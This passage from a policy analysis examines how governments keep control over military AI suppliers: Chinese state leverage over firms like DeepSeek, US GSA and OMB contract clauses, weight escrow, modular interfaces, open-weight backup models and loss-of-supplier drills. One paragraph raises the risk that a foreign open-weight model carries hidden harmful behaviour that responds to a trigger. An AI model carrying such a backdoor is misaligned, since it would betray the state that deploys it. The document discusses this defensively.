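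| Arrangement | What the foreign firm could still do | What the US government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maven on the buyer's machines | Withhold updates and support, or refuse to renew the licence | Order Palantir to do the same |
| European command platform | Little, unless the platform contains its products | Restrict American parts inside the platform |
| Open-weight model on national machines | Stop publishing new versions | Restrict new chips |
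| Shared European computing | Withhold maintenance or spare parts | Restrict new chips |

A ban on new chips would hurt slowly because existing chips would keep working. A European army that ran a model on its own servers would therefore have years to adapt, while one that relied on a model in an American company's cloud might have only minutes.

### China and its private AI firms

The Chinese government has much more power over its AI companies than European governments have over Palantir, and more than the US government has over Anthropic. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property and services. The Communist Party also has branches inside many private firms, and state bodies own small stakes with special rights in some technology companies.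 A Chinese developer that publicly refused a military request could not expect the kind of court protection that Judge Lin gave Anthropic.

China's armed forces buy widely from private companies. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were firms or other suppliers outside the traditional state defence sector. State-owned defence groups still led the list of winners. Secret contracts do not appear in public notices, so the study may understate the role of state firms in the most sensitive work.

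Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the armed forces can run its models without the company's help. The licence for V3, released in December 2024, prohibited military use, but the company dropped that restriction when it released R1 a month later. The tenders are weak evidence that the state compelled anyone, because any army could have downloaded the same files.

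The Chinese state can punish a disobedient supplier more readily and severely, but it still has to find out what the supplier is doing. In 2023 the Chinese military publicly asked for tips about corruption in equipment purchases going back to 2017, which suggests that it had trouble monitoring those purchases.

Legal power also cannot give a government technology that its companies lack. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The training repeatedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to chips from the American firm Nvidia for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Chinese chips have improved since then, but the episode shows that a government can persuade a company to use domestic hardware before it is ready. If the Chinese military wanted a better model from DeepSeek,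 it would still depend on the company's engineers and on the chips they could get.

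## Contract terms and engineering choices that keep control with the state

Before signing a contract, a government can use its bargaining power to secure protections in case of a later dispute with the supplier. Some are promises, such as an agreement to keep an old model running. Others are engineering choices, such as keeping a second model on government servers, and these can still work if the supplier breaks its promises or goes bankrupt.

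The US government has written down many such protections, but mainly for civilian agencies. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that protect against vendor lock-in, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear prices, and rights to code and models that a supplier produces under the contract. But the memo doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI components of national security systems such as command platforms.

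The General Services Administration (GSA) followed with a standard clause for contracts that include language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a policy that officials can use while the agency prepares a formal rule (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's own policies (law firm Wiley Rein, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). A military office that orders a chatbot from GSA's catalogue could therefore benefit, but the Pentagon would not have these protections for a platform it buys directly from Palantir unless officials negotiated similar ones.

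GSA also dropped its earlier demand for a licence covering any lawful government purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft limited the licence to the purposes in each contract and to features the supplier already sold.

The table applies the four tests of practical control to each protection.

| Protection | Use | Inspect | Change | Replace |
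|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced option for wider rights | No | No | Yes, once the state buys them | Partly |
| State-owned data and test sets | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Notice and acceptance tests | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Support for old versions | Yes | No | No | Buys time |
| Export in usable formats | No | No | No | Partly |
| Transition help | No | No | No | Yes |
| Escrow of weights | After release | After release | After release | Partly |
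| Modular interfaces | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Open-weight model on state machines | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### Options, data and test questions

A priced option lets the government buy something later at a price that both sides agree now. A developer might charge $2 million for an option to buy a copy of its model, with the right to alter it, for $10 million at any time in the next five years. Without the option, it could ask for $40 million once the military depended on the model. If *p* is the chance that the military will need the copy, the option costs less on average when

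*2 + 10p < 40p*

At these illustrative prices, the option is worth buying if the chance is above 6.7 per cent. It can still fail if officials forget to use it before it expires, or if it covers the licence but not delivery of the files. An option on today's model may also be worth little in four years, so the contract should cover later versions.

OMB requires agencies to define their own test data for independent evaluations. It says these data should be as close as possible to the data in real use, and that the supplier should not have access to them. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its clause, gave the government ownership of its benchmarks and test methods and let officials keep them secret.

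If an analyst needs two hours to write and check each question, a good test set of 2,000 questions takes 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. A smaller set takes less time but measures accuracy less precisely. A score of 95 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points on 400 questions, compared with about one point on 2,000.

The test questions may not stay secret if the model runs on the developer's servers, because they arrive as ordinary prompts. Officials can run the test on government machines or retire each question after using it. They can also forbid the supplier to keep or train on the prompts, though they may have trouble checking compliance. OMB requires contracts to permanently prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent.

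Usage records can be sensitive even if they contain no prompts. If a headquarters' queries about one port rise from 10 a day to 400, anyone who sees the count may guess where an operation will take place. GSA's final clause calls such records "government usage context", a term that covers records that exist because the government used a model and that reveal the government's methods, priorities or workloads.

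### Updates and old versions

GSA's clause gives a supplier seven calendar days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified the problem, so users could already be relying on the worse model. If the error rate had risen from 1 to 2 per cent, an office that makes 3,000 requests a day would get 210 extra wrong answers in the seven days before the notice was due.

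Notice is more useful if the buyer can try the replacement before losing the old model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the successor model and buyer-run tests. GSA's March draft set the overlap at 30 days for major versions and 15 days for minor ones. But it required only "reasonable effort" from the supplier, and the law firm PilieroMazza reports similar wording in the June draft. A military buyer that cannot tolerate a gap between models should ask for a firm obligation to provide the overlap.

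Acceptance testing keeps a new version out of use until the government approves it. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before they deploy a new version, or to return to the old one if the new one falls short. The government can enforce this on its own servers by configuring them to run only software it has digitally signed, but in a developer's cloud it has to rely on the developer to comply.

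Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that states should repeat the legal review of a weapon when an update changes it enough. The contract would require the manufacturer to cooperate with each review and make any changes the review shows are needed. The state would have to decide how much change makes a new review necessary. If it repeated the full review for every small update, soldiers would wait months for routine repairs, but if it set the threshold too high, several small updates could add up to a new weapon that was never reviewed.

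A 30-day acceptance test would use up all of Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models, leaving no time for security approval. The military could resolve this by giving the new model to low-risk users first and keeping the old one for targeting until testing is complete.

That would work only if the supplier kept the old version available. OMB says agencies should ensure access to the components they need to run and monitor a system for as long as necessary. For a hosted model, someone has to pay for the servers. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year, and 50 cost $10.5 million. Keeping an old model running for a few hundred specialists is therefore cheap, but doing so for a whole armed service may not be. A guarantee of access can also fail if the supplier keeps the model running but stops fixing security holes in the software around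 it.

### Getting the work out

A supplier can hand over every record on a platform and still leave the next supplier with little it can use. If the exported file lists a vehicle as "type 17, status 4, parent 90211", the next supplier needs to know what those codes mean and which unit the last number refers to. GSA's March draft addressed this by requiring open formats and the definitions and relationships needed to reconstruct the data in another system.

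The government should test whether another firm can use its exports before it wants to change suppliers, perhaps by asking one twice a year to load a recent export. The test costs money, but it will reveal missing definitions while the current supplier still has a reason to fix them. Staff would still have to rebuild many workflows after a switch.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 could make this easier. It provides for a Pentagon-wide working group on data ontologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Ontologies are shared definitions of things such as vehicles and units and how they relate. If the Pentagon wrote and owned these definitions, a new supplier could use them instead of starting again. But if each platform adapted them in its own way, the Pentagon would still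 have the problem of translating between platforms, despite the common standard.

GSA's March draft required the supplier to delete all government data and customised models from its systems when the contract ended, unless officials told it otherwise. This protects secrets, but a supplier following the rule could delete the only working copy of a model that the public had paid to tune. Officials should check that the replacement works before they allow the deletion.

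Transition help means the old supplier's staff explain the system and answer questions while the new supplier takes over. OMB says agencies should start planning the transfer of data and other assets as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. The old supplier has little reason to send its best engineers to help a competitor, especially after a dispute. A contract can set hourly rates in advance and hold back part of the payment until the replacement works.

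GSA's final clause makes some suppliers pay decommissioning costs when the government ends a contract for cause, but it caps their liability at 25 per cent of the affected order. If an agency with an $8 million order had $5 million in decommissioning costs, it could recover at most $2 million. The cap makes the risk more acceptable to suppliers, but the public still pays much of the cost of a failed purchase.

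### Escrow of model weights

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral firm holds a supplier's secret files and releases them to the customer only if specified events occur. Businesses have long used escrow for source code, mainly in case a small supplier goes bankrupt. A government could use it for model weights. The developer would keep its model secret in normal times, and the government would receive the weights if one of the specified events occurred.

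The weights alone would not restore the service, so the contract would have to cover several other things.

| What the government needs | Why |
|---|---|
| Serving code | It loads the weights, divides the work among chips and answers many users at once |
| Hardware specification | The code may run only on certain chips, with enough memory and fast connections between them |
| Tuning data and settings | Engineers need them to repeat or correct the military's version |
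| Filters and standing instructions | The same weights can behave differently without them |
| Documentation and past test results | Staff need to know what normal performance looks like |
| Trained staff | Somebody has to install, secure and repair the system |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It would need at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory to process requests. An agency with only 80-gigabyte chips would need at least 13, and the deposited code might not run on them. The agency therefore has to own or reserve suitable computers before the emergency.

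Escrow does not provide trained staff, so the contract could require the developer to train government engineers, who would then rebuild the service from the deposit once a year in a secure room. This rebuild is also the best check that the deposit is complete. The developer must add each new version to the deposit, or the government may eventually receive a model that its staff stopped using two years earlier.

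The trigger for release from escrow should be easy to prove. Bankruptcy, a public announcement that support has ended, and a failure to restore service within 48 hours are all fairly clear. "Material breach" would be much less useful, because lawyers could argue about it for months. Under US bankruptcy law, a customer can usually keep its licence and its rights under a related escrow agreement when a bankrupt supplier tries to abandon the contract.

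The hardest case is a developer refusing service in a dispute over permitted uses. Anthropic would presumably never have agreed in advance to give the Pentagon Claude's weights if it rejected a request, because that would have made its two limits meaningless. A compromise would release the weights to the government after any withdrawal of service, but only for uses the contract already allowed. The military could then continue its existing work while it looked for another supplier. The developer would have to trust the government to respect the limits without supervision, but Anthropic was already doing this with Claude Gov on classified networks.

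Developers have good reasons to resist escrow. A model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a thief could copy the files in hours. Each additional copy is another target for spies, and after release the developer can no longer monitor misuse or withdraw a dangerous version. Under GSA's June draft, contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring interpret this as a response to industry's concerns, so a demand for escrow would probably meet strong opposition. Foreign buyers also risk an American export-control order that prevents the escrow firm from releasing the files.

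### Modular open systems

Modular design is a less drastic way to prepare for a change of supplier. Under 10 U.S.C. 4401, the Pentagon must use a "modular open system approach" to design its major acquisition programmes and, as far as practicable, others. Engineers divide the system into parts that they can add, remove or replace separately. The parts exchange information across agreed boundaries called interfaces.

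In a command platform, the interface between the map and the language model might specify how the platform sends a question, how it identifies the user's clearance, and how the model returns an answer with its sources. Another developer could build a model to the same specification without seeing the platform's code.

A related section of the law normally gives the government government purpose rights in technical data about an interface in a modular system, including these specifications, even if the supplier paid for all the development. Officials must identify the interface in the request for bids and in the contract, and must negotiate reasonable compensation if the supplier funded all the work. The government can then show the specification to a competitor, but it gets no right to the code on either side of the interface. It is less clear how well this works for a platform the military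 licenses as commercial software, because the law grants rights in technical data.

The boundaries between modules affect how much of the system the government can replace. If the map, permissions and workflows form one large module, it can replace only the language model. Smaller modules give it more choice, but engineers then have more connections to test and secure. A common interface can also limit a new model if it does not support something the model can do, such as analysing live video.

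GAO examined 20 weapon programmes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) and found that 14 were at least partly using the modular approach. Other programmes mentioned the extra time and money that planning required. None of the 20 had formally compared the costs and benefits, and most had left important planning elements out of their documents. Programmes pay for modular design early and save money only if they replace a component later, so a manager with a tight budget has a reason to put it off.

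The House committee chairman's draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would tell programmes to tailor the approach to a system's purpose and planned service life. This could help with AI, since a model that will last a year needs different treatment from a warship. The draft would also repeal two neighbouring sections, which set out duties to plan for modular design and provide the necessary expertise. The draft calls these repeals "conforming", so its drafters may have meant to move some of those duties elsewhere. But a programme that GAO would criticise today for poor planning could use "tailoring" as an excuse.

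### Open-weight models on government machines

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use, change and update it without the developer's permission. It can also inspect the model more easily, though not completely. GSA's final clause distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose developers also publish the training code and data. Without the data, a government may not be able to find out why a model makes a certain mistake.

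The main drawback of open-weight models used to be lower quality, but the gap with closed models has narrowed. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores and put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

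The Pentagon mostly has to accept the larger gap. The Congressional Research Service explains that the defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. An ally without such a ban could use Kimi but would have to consider whether the developer had hidden harmful behaviour in the weights. Running the model on a disconnected network would stop it from sending secrets abroad, but not from responding to a hidden trigger.

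*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that even fully American suppliers, namely Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, had objected to GSA's possible exclusion of open models. The final clause relaxed some rules on foreign control for fully open models, but not for open-weight ones.

At the rate of progress METR measured, a model six months ahead can handle software tasks roughly three times as long. The advantage will be much smaller for routine work such as summarising short reports. The practical gap also depends on how long each model takes to reach a classified network. If approvals took three months for a closed model but only one month for an open-weight model on already approved servers, a six-month gap would shrink to four.

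In an illustrative case, a headquarters gives a model 1,000 tasks a day. The closed model completes 940 correctly and the open-weight one 900. Over a full year, the open-weight model would produce 14,600 fewer correct results. If the headquarters relied on the closed model and lost access to it for ten days, it would miss out on 9,400. On this measure alone, the closed model is better unless it is unavailable for more than about 15 days a year.

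But the headquarters can do better than either by using the closed model every day and keeping the open-weight one ready. It would then lose only 400 correct results in a ten-day interruption, plus whatever it lost while switching. A state might still prefer to use the open-weight model every day for work that a supplier could refuse on principle, or for a few tasks where any interruption would be disastrous.

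A backup model needs regular maintenance. Engineers have to check that nobody altered the downloaded files, keep the serving software secure and repeat the tests after each change. If they tune the model on secret reports, the new weights may reveal some of that material, so the weights must be protected as secrets too. The fiscal 2026 act requires a Pentagon security policy covering threats such as poisoned data and unauthorised access, and guidance from the National Security Agency on preventing the theft or sabotage of AI.

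Staffing is probably harder than buying the computers. A week has 168 hours, so the military needs about five people to keep one technical post filled day and night, allowing for leave and training. Two posts need ten people, plus the people who tune and test the models. A contractor could provide these staff, but then the military would depend on that contractor instead.

### A loss-of-supplier exercise

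The military can test its preparations by withdrawing a model on purpose. Before the exercise, staff choose the most important tasks and record how well the current model does them on questions with known answers. An independent team then blocks access at noon on a normal working day. The supplier's engineers are not allowed to help, and the substitute must not rely on that supplier's cloud. Staff keep a separate working system available for real emergencies.

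The team measures how many hours each task is out of service, how far accuracy falls and which functions staff cannot restore. The following results are illustrative.

| Task | Test items | Correct before noon | Correct with substitute | Hours to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise reports | 200 | 188 | 182 | 2 |
| Translate messages | 100 | 92 | 84 | 3 |
| Match vehicle sightings to records | 150 | 135 | 117 | 9 |
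| Draft supply plans | 50 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| Spot intruders in network logs | 100 | 95 | 0 | Not restored after 72 |

On the four tasks that staff restored, accuracy fell from 91.8 to 84.6 per cent. Including the task they could not restore, it fell from 92.3 to 70.5 per cent. Reporting only the first comparison would make the substitute look far better than it was.

The delays also show what to fix. Perhaps vehicle matching took nine hours because the prompts relied on the old model's answer format. Staff could fix that with a few days' work. The network task might have depended on an agent built with the old developer's own tools, in which case the military would need to rebuild the agent or keep a simpler program as a backup.

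A useful exercise would disrupt normal work. One with 40 people over three days would use 120 days of staff time. Officers may be tempted to announce the date months ahead, choose easy tasks or let the supplier's engineers quietly help, any of which would make the results look too good. The military should also run a version in which it loses the command platform.

The removal of Claude tested some of the same things, but over seven months and while Anthropic was still under orders to cooperate. Officials would also have learned from a timed exercise how long they would have to keep Claude under the "government powers" that Tillipman mentions.

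### Who would enforce the terms

Most of these protections need officials who can write them, notice a breach and insist on a remedy. GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are depriving the Pentagon of the people who could do this work, and describes the acquisition workforce as "hollowed out".

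The same strategy treats security approvals, testing and contracting processes as possible obstacles to speed. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that are not in statute. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says the board's work is necessary but that the Pentagon now faces the harder job of building its workforce, policies and infrastructure. This seems right, because some approvals cause pointless delay. But the board could waive an acceptance test to meet a supplier's release date, and there might be few people left who could explain what the test was for.

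Officials may also have less information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply reduced its central work on testing major weapons, and questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data from proprietary systems to monitor them. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warned that the defence bill Congress was considering in 2025 would weaken requirements for price data and testing. An official who doesn't know what a product costs to make will have trouble judging whether $10 million is a fair price for an option.

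AI could relieve some of the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* says AI can cut work such as generating contracts from weeks to hours, and warns that a smaller workforce may struggle with the old methods. A model could also compare hundreds of contracts and find those without an exit clause. Officials should probably not use a supplier's own model to check that supplier's contract. A person still has to decide which terms are worth insisting on.

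Testing updates need not take many specialists. If eight suppliers each released four updates a year, and three people spent ten working days testing each of the 32 updates, the work would take 960 person-days, or between four and five full-time staff. If ten commands each repeated all the tests, they would need about 44 staff. These figures are illustrative and leave out the work of writing the tests, but they are a good argument for a shared team. The fiscal 2026 act requires such a team to develop a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models, including standards for performance and testing.

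Congress could also put the most important protections into statute, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The modular design rule is already in statute, yet GAO found that programmes were planning for it poorly. Congress could also require a yearly loss-of-supplier exercise, with results sent to the congressional defence committees. That requirement might be easier to enforce, because the committees could tell from the date and figures whether the exercise had taken place.
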